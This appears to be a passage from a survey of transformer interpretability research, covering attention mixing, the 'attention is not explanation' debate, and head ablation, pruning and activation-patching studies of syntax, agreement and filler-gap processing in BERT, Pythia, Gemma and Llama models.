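BERT's best direct-object head is in layer 8, after seven layers have revised every vector. When the head attends from "flight" to "Book", it receives the hidden state at the position of "Book", which may also contain information about "me", "the" or "flight" itself.

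Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, estimated how much of each word remains at its own position in BERT. They calculated how strongly each hidden state responds to small changes in each input word, and converted the responses into shares that add up to 100%. The median share for the word at the same position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another word had a larger share in 30% of cases.

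These shares are larger than they look, because the texts had 58 tokens on average and an even split would give each token less than 2%. Brunner and colleagues also trained a simple linear transformation to recover the original word from its hidden state. Even in the last layer, it picked the right word from the text 93% of the time. So the state at "Book" can usually still be identified as belonging to "Book", but it also contains much other information. "This head attends from objects to verbs" is a fair description of the head's attention weights, but we can't infer from it that the head collects information about the verb itself. The head might be collecting information about the verb's subject that an earlier layer stored at the verb's position.

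Brunner and colleagues also proved that different attention weights can produce the same output. A value vector in BERT has 64 entries. In a text with many more tokens than that, some of the value vectors must be combinations of others, so weight can shift between them without changing the total. They proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect, and called the remainder *effective attention*. With this measure, the middle-layer peak in attention to the separator disappeared. But in texts of fewer than 64 tokens, effective attention is the same as ordinary attention. Most treebank sentences are that short, so the proof is more of a problem for studies of long passages than for the accuracy figures on single relations.

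Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested the effects of mixing on a grammatical task. They trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the missing verb after a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets" should be singular or plural, and it was right 96% of the time. The model makes its prediction from the final state of an extra marker. They measured each word's importance by replacing the word with an "unknown" token and recording the change in the prediction. They compared these scores with the marker's attention to each word, averaged over the heads in a layer.

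| Layer | Raw attention | Attention rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The numbers are rank correlations with importance. Raw attention is a good guide to importance in the first layer, where each position still represents a single word, but it is useless in layers 3 and 4.

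Rollout and flow are Abnar and Zuidema's two corrections, which trace attention back to the input words. Rollout assumes that half of each new state comes from the old state at the same position and half from attention:

$$A = 0.5\,W_{att} + 0.5\,I$$

Rollout then multiplies these matrices from layer to layer. Suppose that in layer 1 "cabinets" gives 0.8 of its attention to "key" and 0.2 to itself, and that in layer 2 the marker gives all its attention to "cabinets". The attention map for layer 2 shows no link between the marker and "key". Rollout assigns "key" a 0.4 share of the state at "cabinets". Half of that passes to the marker, so "key" gets a share of at least 0.2 there. Flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could travel from each word to the marker.

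Both corrections worked well here but hardly helped on a sentiment task with a small BERT-type model, where no method's correlation with a gradient-based measure of importance exceeded 0.14. Both corrections also ignore the lengths of the value vectors. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses rollout but notes that it does not describe exactly how the hidden states change. Because both studies average over heads, neither can measure what a single syntax head contributes.

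### "Attention is not explanation"

The best-known dispute about attention weights took place in 2019 and mostly concerned LSTMs rather than transformers. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. In the models under dispute, a single attention layer combines the LSTM's hidden states, and the model predicts from the result.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested models with attention on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They found that neither was consistently true.

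The average correlations between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset. Replacing the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately raised the range to 0.48 to 0.84. Randomly shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction. The experiments also included a search for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave almost the same prediction. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model was equally sure that the review was negative. The main exception was detecting diabetes in medical records, where a few words are decisive and moving attention away from them changed positive predictions.

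In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) erased items from the attention layer of models that classify reviews and questions. Erasing the item with the most weight usually had more effect than erasing a random one, but in their main type of model, erasing the top item left the decision unchanged more than 84% of the time on every dataset. They then erased items one by one until the decision changed. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, ranking the items by gradient took fewer erasures than ranking them by attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

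In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's finding of weak correlations but not their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the altered weights. Attention also wasn't necessary for some of the tasks. Making all the weights equal lowered the score on news articles only from 0.964 to 0.960, so it is no surprise that shuffling them made little difference there.

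Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to copy the original predictions while using different attention. This worked, though the weights differed less than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. To see whether the new weights were as informative as the originals, they gave both to a simpler model that sees each word without its context:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews (sentences) | Film reviews (full) |
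|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The original weights helped the simpler model on all four tasks, so they can't be arbitrary. The alternative weights did much worse on three. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide a plausible explanation of a prediction, but that their results should concern anyone who wants the single faithful account of how the model reached it.

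None of these experiments involved a transformer, and Serrano and Smith warn that models with several heads may behave differently. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) also points out that the dispute was about which input words are responsible for a particular prediction, and that other methods are designed to identify those words. By contrast, a claim that a head tracks direct objects is about its behaviour over many sentences. A head in BERT may attend from objects to verbs whether or not other weights would have led to the same prediction about a film review.

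The results on mixing do carry over to transformers. Both critical studies found that attention was a better guide to importance when the encoder kept words separate, and BERT's middle layers mix them heavily. Abnar and Zuidema's results on verb number show the same problem in a transformer on a grammatical task.

The redundancy seen in LSTM classifiers probably exists in transformers too. An LSTM classifier often made the same decision without the item it attended to most, because the rest of the text contained the same evidence. In a transformer, information about a verb can reach its object through many heads and layers, and pruning studies suggest that the model can often do without some of them.

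More recently, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why a language model sometimes uses a word after being told not to. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.2% of the attention when the model obeyed and 1.1% when it didn't. The words "Do not" received 0.6% either way. These averages over heads could hide one head that behaved differently, but they show that attention can look almost the same whether or not the model obeys.

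### Reading heads from their weight matrices

Another approach is to ignore attention patterns and examine the matrices that a head learned in training. These are the same for every sentence, so the results can't depend on the choice of corpus.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, used the half of the head that attention maps leave out. They multiplied the value and output matrices by the matrices that convert words into vectors and vectors into next-word scores:

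$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

Each row of *M* corresponds to one token in the vocabulary and estimates which tokens the head would promote if it attended to that token. The test for a relation such as adjective and comparative was how often, across a list of word pairs, the right answer ("stronger" for "strong") was among the highest entries in the first word's row.

They did this for 20 relations in six models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores for comparatives had a correlation of 0.86 with what the heads promoted when the model processed text. The correlation was only 0.36 for the last letter of a word, perhaps because some heads do different things in different contexts. The scores also predicted effects on the model's behaviour. Switching off the heads with the highest scores for comparatives reduced performance on that task from 0.91 to 0.20, while switching off random heads reduced it only to 0.82.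 Switching off the high-scoring heads also reduced performance on other tasks, from 0.92 to 0.63, so those heads did more than form comparatives.

This is much better evidence of function than an attention map, but the method doesn't transfer easily to syntax. "Strong" and "stronger" are related in any sentence, whereas "dog" is the object of "saw" in "they saw the dog" but not in "the dog saw them", and *M* has the same entry for both sentences. The threshold problem also remains. Elhelo and Geva counted a head as implementing a relation if it got at least 15% of the pairs right, a figure they chose by trying several and comparing the results with randomly initialized heads.

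Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compared heads with one another. This could be useful if several heads share a grammatical computation. In the smallest GPT-2, a vector has 768 entries, but each head reads from and writes to only 64 of the possible directions. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured the overlap between the directions that one head writes to and those that a later head reads from:

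$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

The angles $\theta_i$ compare the two sets of directions, starting with the closest match. The score is 64 if the sets are identical and 0 if every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. Two random sets would score about 5.3 on average. Earlier work had found connections between heads by running the model on sentences with repeated names, and several of those connections had high scores.

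The measure shows which heads are well placed to pass information to each other, but not whether they do so in a given sentence or what the information is. The results also depend on how one measures the connection. The new score and an older one had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 over all pairs of heads, but only −0.25 to 0.19 among the pairs that either score placed in its top 3%. The two scores therefore largely rank the strongest connections differently, and those are the ones researchers care about most. Similarly, different methods identify different heads as the best syntax heads.

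### Correspondence without influence

Correspondence is a claim about which positions receive the attention weight, so it doesn't depend on how much influence the weights have. The head that picks the right verb for 86.8% of direct objects does so whatever the lengths of the value vectors. But the claim is only about the verb's position in layer 8, after earlier layers have mixed in a lot of information from other positions.

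Premise 3 does not hold in general for causal use. A very low weight is more informative than a high one, because a head can't pass much directly from a position it hardly attends to unless the vector there is extremely long. But the information may still arrive through a third word, as "key" reached the marker through "cabinets" in the rollout example. So the poor scores of subject heads are weak evidence that BERT makes little use of subjects, and the high scores of object heads are weak evidence that it relies on those heads.

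The evidence for the object head is still stronger than for most heads. It links ordinary words, whose vectors are usually of normal length, and the words it directs to the separator are mostly ones that can't be objects. It probably carries some information from verbs to their objects. To find out whether the rest of the model uses that information, researchers have to change the head and see what happens.

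## Removing heads from a trained model

The natural way to test whether a model uses a head is ablation, which means switching off part of the model. If BERT relies on its best direct-object head, removing it should make the model worse at handling objects but leave most of its other grammar intact. But the result depends on what replaces the head's output, and many ablation studies measure something other than grammar.

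### What replaces the head

The simplest way to remove a head is to set its output to zero. But the later layers were trained with the head's usual output, which may be far from zero. For example, one entry in the output might be 5.1 when the subject is singular and 4.9 when it is plural. Setting the entry to 0 removes this difference of 0.2, but it also shifts the entry by about 5, which never happened in training. Replacing the entry with its average, 5.0, removes the difference without the large shift.

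Another option is to disturb only a head's attention pattern, as Rivière and Trott did in their study of Pythia models and ambiguous nouns such as "lamb". They set the head's query and key matrices to zero. In the standard formula, this makes every score 0, so each available word gets the same weight and the head passes on a plain average of the value vectors. In a second version, they reset the two matrices to their values from the first step of training. For comparison, they did the same to other heads in the same layer.

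Each model's score measured how well the distances between its vectors for a noun in different sentences predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were. In the smaller of the two models, zeroing the matrices of the two candidate heads removed 21% more of the intact model's score than zeroing those of the control heads. When the matrices were reset instead, the figure was 33%, so the choice of replacement had a large effect on the result.

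One of the two candidates, head 2 of layer 3, was largely positional. Disturbing it still hurt the model's performance late in training, presumably because the previous word was always the modifier. So a model can depend on a head for a task even if the head is not specific to the relation the task involves.

### Pruning a translation model

Voita and colleagues removed heads on a much larger scale and let further training decide which ones to keep. They had already labelled the encoder heads of their translation models as positional, syntactic (by their 10% rule) or attending to rare words. Their method works like this:

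1. Take a fully trained model and multiply each encoder head's output by a gate $g_i$ between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). The gate is the same for every sentence.
2. Add a penalty for open gates to the training objective. A plain count of open gates won't work because it changes in jumps, which gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. Each gate is therefore random during training, and the penalty uses the expected number that are not closed:

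$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i \bigl(1 - P(g_i = 0)\bigr)$$

3. Continue training the encoder and the gates. The decoder, which writes the translation, stays fixed so that it can't take over the work of the encoder heads.
4. Remove the heads whose gates have closed. In practice, nearly every gate ends up almost completely open or closed. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer heads.

If three gates have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of not being closed, for example, the penalty is 1.5$\lambda$.

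Voita and colleagues measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. Cutting the encoder from 48 heads to 10 lowered the score by only 0.15 on the WMT data, and cutting it to 4 lowered the score by 0.25 on subtitles.

The heads with identifiable functions lasted longest. Voita and colleagues show the functions of the remaining heads only for the subtitles model, where every function they had identified was still present when 17 heads remained. They concluded that these functions are the most important for translation.

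This is reasonable evidence that the functions matter, but weaker evidence about particular heads. The encoder's weights kept changing during pruning, and some functions moved between heads. For instance, positional heads began to track grammatical relations as other heads disappeared. A syntax head in the pruned model may therefore have had a different function in the original. The penalty also encourages combining functions in one head, since a head with two functions incurs half the penalty of two heads with one function each.

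The pruning results also don't show that syntax heads matter more than positional ones, because both kinds survived. Before pruning, Voita and colleagues estimated each head's contribution to the model's predictions by tracing the score of the top prediction back through the network. The highest-ranked heads were mostly positional. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, so we can't tell from a lower score whether the model has become worse at grammar.

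In a further experiment, they put gates on all 144 heads of the WMT model, including those in the decoder and those that link it to the encoder. BLEU did not fall when the gates removed all but 14 encoder heads, 31 decoder heads and 30 linking heads. The encoder, where they had found the syntax heads, lost the largest share of its heads.

Pruning the model from 144 heads to 26 lowered its BLEU score from 29.6 to 28.9. A model with the same 26 heads, trained from random weights, reached 28.4. The pruned model therefore kept something useful from its original training, though this could be in its other weights as well as in the surviving heads.

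### Removing heads without retraining

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set heads' outputs to zero in a large English-French translation model and in a BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did not retrain the models afterwards, so the removed heads' functions could not move to other heads through training.

Removing encoder heads one at a time from the translation model changed BLEU significantly for only eight of the 96 heads, and in four of those eight cases the score improved. The largest drop was 0.53, from a baseline of 36.05.

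They also tried keeping only the best head in a layer. Doing this to one layer of the translation model lowered its score by more than 13 BLEU points, but BERT did not get significantly worse whichever layer was reduced. Layer 8 of BERT contains the three heads that Clark and colleagues found to be best at direct objects, determiners and subjects. Keeping one of the layer's 12 heads removes at least two of those three, yet accuracy fell by only 0.72%.

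This result is evidence against a large role for these heads in the task, but it is weak evidence about how BERT handles grammatical objects, because the task may not need much grammar. BERT could often predict whether one sentence follows from another by comparing their words.

To remove heads from many layers at once, Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by how much a small change in each one's contribution affected the model's error. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeably hurting performance. Beyond that, performance fell sharply.

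A comparison with Voita and colleagues suggests that retraining helps a lot. When Michel and colleagues kept only 20% of the self-attention heads in either the encoder or the decoder, BLEU fell by about six points, to around 30. Voita and colleagues kept a similar share of encoder heads (10 of 48) and lost 0.15 points. The models and the methods of choosing heads differ, but much of the gap is probably due to the remaining weights adapting during retraining.

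Aoyama and Wilcox tested how removing a head affects how well a model's word probabilities predict human reading times. They compared this effect with the head's syntax score, which is how often its strongest attention matches a dependency relation. In Pythia models, the two were only weakly related. In GPT-2-type models with one or two layers, removing heads with higher syntax scores tended to improve the predictions. Removing a head can therefore change a model's output without showing what role the head plays in grammar.

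### Removing syntax heads and testing grammar

A more direct test is to remove heads selected by their match to a grammatical relation, then measure the model's grammar. In *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026) ran this test on the decoders GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B.

Sashida and colleagues looked at phrases such as "sat on the chair". In Universal Dependencies, "chair" attaches to "sat" and "on" attaches to "chair", so "sat" and "on" are linked only through "chair". They ranked all heads by how often they connected the verb and the noun, and again by how often they connected the verb and the preposition. They then flattened the attention of the top 10% of heads in each ranking.

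Flattening means spreading a head's attention evenly over the available tokens. Sashida and colleagues left the weight on the first token unchanged, since that token is usually an attention sink. If the fifth token gives 0.6 of its attention to the first, they split the remaining 0.4 equally among the second through fifth tokens, 0.1 each.

They measured the effect on two tests. BLiMP consists of pairs of English sentences, and the model should give the grammatical one a higher probability. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage and requires the wider context. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

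| Heads flattened | Drop on BLiMP (points) | Drop on LAMBADA (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for verb and noun | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| Top 10% for verb and preposition | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both sets | 7.11 | 32.99 |

All these drops were larger than those from flattening the same number of random heads, so these heads do something that affects grammar and that random heads don't do. But the case for syntax heads is weaker than this result suggests.

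The top 10% of GPT-2 XL's heads is 120 heads, a very large group for one relation, yet flattening the verb-noun group lowered the BLiMP score by only 1.35 points. Flattening the heads that connect verbs and prepositions, which are often adjacent, caused a larger drop. The best head for these pairs in GPT-2 XL found 71.1% of them, but only 56.6% when Sashida and colleagues left out adjacent words. For verbs and nouns, leaving out adjacent words made almost no difference. So some of the damage may come from losing heads that attend to nearby words.

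Accuracy on LAMBADA fell much more, by 25 points, which also suggests that the heads have a general role. The two drops aren't directly comparable, because guessing gives 50% on BLiMP and almost nothing on LAMBADA, but a drop that large is hard to explain if the heads handle only prepositional phrases.

The random heads matched the selected ones in number but not in layer. In GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-8B, the selected heads were mostly in earlier layers, where a change can affect all later layers. Random heads from the same layers would have been a better control.

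Luo (2021), in *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?*, did match the layers. Luo scored each head of BERT and RoBERTa by how well its attention recovered the phrases of a sentence, such as noun phrases, then removed the best or worst heads from every layer. On a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, BERT stayed above 80% with the worst seven heads removed from each layer, more than ten points higher than with the best seven removed. In RoBERTa, however, removing the worst heads did more harm than removing the best, for up to six heads per layer. Luo didn't test grammar itself, so these results show only how useful the heads are for understanding questions.

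The closest test for BERT's grammar comes from Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*. They trained a classifier on top of BERT to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, using 67 constructions from BLiMP. They didn't use attention maps to select heads. For each construction, they estimated how much each head added to the classifier's accuracy, averaged over many combinations *A* of other heads:

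$$\varphi_h = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{A \in Q} \bigl[ V(A \cup h) - V(A) \bigr]$$

Here *V* is the accuracy with a given set of heads, and *Q* is the collection of combinations. The researchers grouped constructions that depended on similar heads, removed the ten heads most important for one construction, and tested the model on all the other constructions.

For three of the six groups of constructions tested in BERT, removing heads lowered accuracy significantly more on constructions from the same group than on the rest. Only two of 125 random groups showed such a difference. Comparing constructions is a useful control because removing heads should hurt all of them about equally if it merely damages the model.

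The comparison is partly circular, since the groups consist of constructions that rely on similar heads. It is still interesting because many of the groups also make linguistic sense. One contains mostly constructions with words such as "ever", which are grammatical only in certain contexts ("the truck has ever tipped over" is ungrammatical). BERT therefore seems to use some of the same heads for related constructions. But Fekete and Bjerva didn't check what these heads attend to, so we don't know whether the direct-object head is among them.

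### When other heads do the same job

A head can have a role even if removing it changes nothing, because another head may do the same job. Suppose a model scores 80% on a test with either or both of two heads, and 60% with neither. Removing just one leaves the score at 80%, so testing them one at a time would make both look useless.

Rivière and Trott's larger model may be an example. They disturbed the six heads that attended most reliably to the modifier and compared them with control heads from the same layers. The extra damage was about one-thirtieth of that in the smaller model, which has 24 heads to the larger model's 384. It appeared mostly in the first twelve layers, and by the final layers disturbing the six heads did no more damage than disturbing the controls. Information about the modifier probably reached the noun by other routes.

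The evidence for syntax is similar. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) examined how language models carry out syntactic transformations of sentences. Zeroing heads one at a time showed that several contributed to each transformation and none was indispensable. The feed-forward blocks, which process each word separately between the attention steps, contributed more than the heads.

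*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) found redundancy in the hidden states too. It split each word's vector into two parts and estimated how much information each contained about the word's depth in the parse tree. The two amounts added up to more than the total in the whole vector, so some of the information must have been in both parts. Removing a head that supplies only one copy might then have little effect.

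These results show that heads overlap before any are removed, but not that one head changes its behaviour to compensate for the loss of another. To test that, researchers would need to compare the remaining head's output before and after the removal. Voita and colleagues did see functions move between heads, but only when they trained the model further.

Removing heads in groups helps with overlap, as does the averaging that Fekete and Bjerva used. In the invented example, a head adds 20 points when the other is absent and nothing when the other is present, so its average contribution is 10 points. Fekete and Bjerva's estimates would still miss some backups, because the researchers stopped sampling a combination once fewer than half of the heads remained.

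### When removal damages the model in general

The opposite mistake is to credit a head with a grammatical role because the model does worse at grammar without it. Fekete and Bjerva warn that replacing a head's output with zeros gives later layers input unlike anything they normally receive, so it is hard to separate the head's importance from the harm the zeros do. Even irrelevant heads can appear to matter, as the random heads did in Elhelo and Geva's test on comparatives.

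Experiments that remove syntax heads need a control that removes randomly chosen heads, preferably the same number from the same layers. This control doesn't fully rule out general disruption as the cause of errors, because a syntax head may have a larger output than a typical head, so zeroing it would disrupt the model more. Replacing the head's output with its average instead of zero reduces this risk. Researchers can also test unrelated constructions, since removing a head that handles only objects shouldn't affect reflexives.

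Researchers can also strengthen heads instead of removing them. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) multiplied the outputs of three heads in Pythia 1B by a factor greater than 1. Accuracy rose or stayed the same on BLiMP's filler-gap sentences, in which a word such as "what" stands for a missing part later on ("Brett knew what many waiters find"). General damage to the model can't easily explain an improvement. But strengthening the heads also affected other kinds of sentences, and the study suggests that the three heads may have a broader role in sentence structure than the one they were selected for.

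## Tracing agreement and long-distance relations in decoder models

Removing a head can make a model worse at grammar for reasons unrelated to grammar. In activation patching, a less disruptive method, researchers replace a head's output with the one it produced for a slightly different sentence, then check whether the model's prediction changes to match. Recent studies have applied this method to decoders, mostly to study subject-verb agreement, where attention maps gave some of their least convincing results.

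### Swapping one head's output between two sentences

Take two unfinished sentences, "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". The first should continue with "is" and the second with "are". To test whether a head carries the number of the subject, researchers do the following:

1. They run the model on the plural sentence and save the head's output at the last word, "cabinet".
2. They run the model on the singular sentence, but replace the head's output at "cabinet" with the saved one. The rest of the network runs as usual.
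3. They measure how far the probabilities of "is" and "are" have moved towards those for the plural sentence.

If the head's output doesn't depend on the subject's number, the saved output is nearly the same as the one it replaces, so swapping it in changes little. If the output does depend on the number, the model may now predict "are", although the subject is still "key".

The two sentences used for patching should differ in only one respect. "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinet" differ in the number of both nouns, so patching between them would mix the effect of the subject with that of the nearer noun.

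Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used such pairs on Pythia 1B, a decoder with 16 layers of 8 heads. They measured the gap between the two verb forms:

$$G = \log \frac{p(\text{correct form})}{p(\text{other form})}$$

The average gap was 3.48, which makes the correct form about 32 times as probable as the other. When they patched head 7 in layer 13 (counting from zero), the gap became −1.25, and the other form was now about 3.5 times as probable. A complete switch to the other sentence's predictions would have brought the gap to −3.48, so this one head produced 68% of the switch:

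$$\frac{3.48 - (-1.25)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} = 0.68$$

The researchers write the sentences and know which word is the subject, so this method doesn't need a parsed corpus. They score a head by its effect on the verb, wherever its attention goes, which means they don't have to decide how much attention counts as a link. They must still decide how large an effect is worth reporting, but this was easy in Pythia 1B because, apart from one weaker head in layer 15, the other heads had negligible effects.

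Timing is also less of a problem. The patch is at the last word before the verb, so a head that changes the prediction must act early enough to do so.

### How the subject's number reaches the verb

*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) traces the subject's number through Gemma 2B, a small decoder from Google. The paper's English sentences have a relative clause between the subject and the verb, as in "The executive that embarrassed the manager has".

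They first patched whole layers at each word. In the early layers, patching the subject noun strongly affected the predicted verb. The information then reached the last word through the attention heads of layer 13. When they patched heads individually, head 7 in that layer had the largest effect, followed by head 4 in layer 17. Another head in layer 17 pushed the prediction towards the wrong verb form.

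Most of the direct effect on the verb comes from feed-forward blocks, especially the one in layer 13, which runs just after that layer's heads. One neuron contributes most of any in that block. Positive values of the neuron make "are" and "were" more probable, while negative values favor "is", "has" and "was". Ferrando and Costa-jussà compared the output of head 7 with the neuron's input weights and found that the head raises the neuron's value after plural subjects and lowers it after singular ones.

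The number also has a simple form in the head's output. Ferrando and Costa-jussà calculated the direction in which this output varied most across their English sentences, and that direction clearly separated singular from plural subjects. They then added it to the head's output in Spanish sentences, or subtracted it:

$$o' = o \pm \alpha\, v_{\text{English}}$$

Here $v_{\text{English}}$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength, which they chose on separate sentences. Adding the direction made the model prefer a plural verb after a singular Spanish subject, and subtracting it made the model prefer a singular verb after a plural one. Other predictions hardly changed, and general damage to the model wouldn't have such a specific effect. In one example, the singular forms "era", "es" and "fue" dropped out of the ten most probable next words and the plural forms "son" and "eran" came in,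 while "de" and "en" stayed.

Patching on Spanish sentences identified the same three heads with the same roles. The later feed-forward blocks differed somewhat, and one neuron in layer 17 promoted plural verbs in several languages other than English. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also found a leading head of this kind in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, steering weakened the model's preference for the correct Spanish verb but reversed it only for plural subjects.

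Yao and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Pythia 1B, a model from a different family. Ten feed-forward neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns. One head in layer 13 carries the subject's number to the last word, where eight later neurons adjust the probabilities of the verb forms, some of them in the wrong direction. The table shows how much of the gap disappeared when the researchers replaced these 19 components' outputs with their averages, and how much of the switch occurred when they patched them.

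| Test sentences | Gap lost with averages (%) | Switch from patching (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase after the subject ("The key to the cabinet") | 78 | 83 |
| Subject relative clause ("The key that opens the cabinet") | 86 | 89 |
| Object relative clause ("The key that the guard lost") | 76 | 80 |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67 | 78 |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 73 | 82 |

Yao and colleagues selected the components using only the first kind of sentence, so the other rows are good evidence that the mechanism is fairly general. But the mechanism isn't complete, since another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry number, and the 19 components failed on sentences with an added adverb. Yao and colleagues also picked some of the neurons by hand.

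### Questions and other sentences with a missing object

Agreement only requires the model to pass on whether the subject is singular or plural. But in "what did she buy", the model has to treat "what" (the filler) as the object of "buy", even though the usual object position (the gap) is empty.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, published in April 2026, used patching to study filler-gap sentences in three Pythia models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and two Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 12 billion. It covered seven constructions, including these:

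| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler | Expected next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | The man knows who the teacher liked | The man knows that the teacher liked | full stop / "her" |
| Cleft | It was the man that the boss scared | It was clear that the boss scared | full stop / "him" |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the dancer is listening to | That the dancer is listening to | "is" / "you" |
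| Topicalization | Actually, the kid the guest hated | Actually, the guest hated | full stop / "them" |

The sentence can end at "liked" after "who", but after "that" the verb still needs an object, such as "her". The researchers swapped the outputs of individual components between the two versions and measured how much the odds of the two continuations changed.

Of the 128 heads in Pythia 1B, heads 5 and 6 in layer 7 and head 2 in layer 9 stood out at the last word across the constructions. They can't simply be responding to the word "who", because the fillers include "the man" and "the kid". Distance doesn't explain the result either, because pairs such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", whose linked words are about as far apart, gave a different pattern. The same three heads also stood out in 20 natural sentences with embedded questions. In the other models, the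 constructions also shared a small set of heads, although relative clauses gave higher scores than the rest in Gemma 3.

The study also tested distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to have the largest possible effect when patched. Its results were much weaker on new vocabulary and sentence templates, whereas plain patching gave consistent results on both the original and the new sentences. Trained probes have a similar weakness. Yao and colleagues used distributed alignment search to show that nearly all the effect of their agreement head passes through one of its 256 dimensions. They checked this on new sentence pairs, but with the same template, so the finding is less secure than the one about the head itself.

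By contrast, the study found no shared mechanism across eight constructions that allow words such as "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context such as "No student has liked". In sentences with "No", the information reached the last word in earlier layers than in other constructions, and the most important heads and feed-forward blocks for conditionals differed from those for superlatives. The study suggests that these words depend on both syntax and meaning, in ways that vary between constructions. Fekete and Bjerva had found that BERT relies on similar heads for many of the constructions with "ever" and related words. The results could differ because of the models or the methods, since Fekete and Bjerva removed heads and trained a classifier on top of BERT.

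### What strengthening the filler-gap heads does

As the researchers increased the multiplier on the three Pythia heads' outputs from 0.8 to 1.5, accuracy on BLiMP rose steadily for most types of filler-gap sentence that had room for improvement. These included sentences with a missing subject, although the researchers had used only sentences with a missing object to find the heads.

Agreement also improved, but only when a phrase or clause with another noun came between the subject and the verb. Performance on reflexives, quantifiers and words such as "any" improved noticeably too, although patching had found no shared mechanism for "any" and similar words. The three heads may therefore help the model with sentence structure more generally, whether or not there is a gap.

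Gains on a practical task were modest. HANS is a test of inference for models that rely too much on shared words. For example, "The lawyer was helped by the judge" doesn't imply "The lawyer helped the judge", although the words are almost the same. The researchers strengthened the filler-gap heads of a Gemma 3 1B model tuned to follow instructions:

| Factor | Accuracy on HANS (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 51.6 |
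| 1.0 (unchanged) | 52.3 |
| 1.2 | 53.5 |
| 1.5 | 54.9 |

The scores rise in the expected order, but guessing would give about 50%, so even the best result is poor. The study doesn't report the effect of strengthening random heads, so the gain of 2.6 points is only weak evidence that these particular heads help with inference.

### Heads move information and feed-forward blocks use it

Feed-forward blocks process each word separately, so they can't get information directly from the subject, but they can use any information the heads have moved to the last word. In filler-gap sentences, early feed-forward blocks seem to process the filler, heads in the middle layers carry the result to the verb, and later blocks help produce the next word. This is much like the mechanism for agreement.

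*On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, published in January 2026, estimated how much each kind of component contributes to syntactic transformations, such as turning "The teacher graded the exams" into "The exams were graded by the teacher". It covered ten transformations in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers used ablation rather than patching. They zeroed one component *c* at a time and measured the drop in the probability of a word that indicates the correct transformation:

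$$\Delta p^{(c)} = p_{\text{intact}} - p_{\text{without } c}$$

Feed-forward blocks accounted for 65% of the total drop and attention for 35%. About 38% of the contribution came from layers 24 to 32, and the probability of the correct word was close to zero before layer 20.

The 65% figure may overstate how much feed-forward blocks contribute to syntax. Zeroing heads one at a time underestimates attention's contribution if several heads carry the same information. Late feed-forward blocks also help produce words in general, so zeroing one could lower the probability of the right word even if it had no specific role in syntax.

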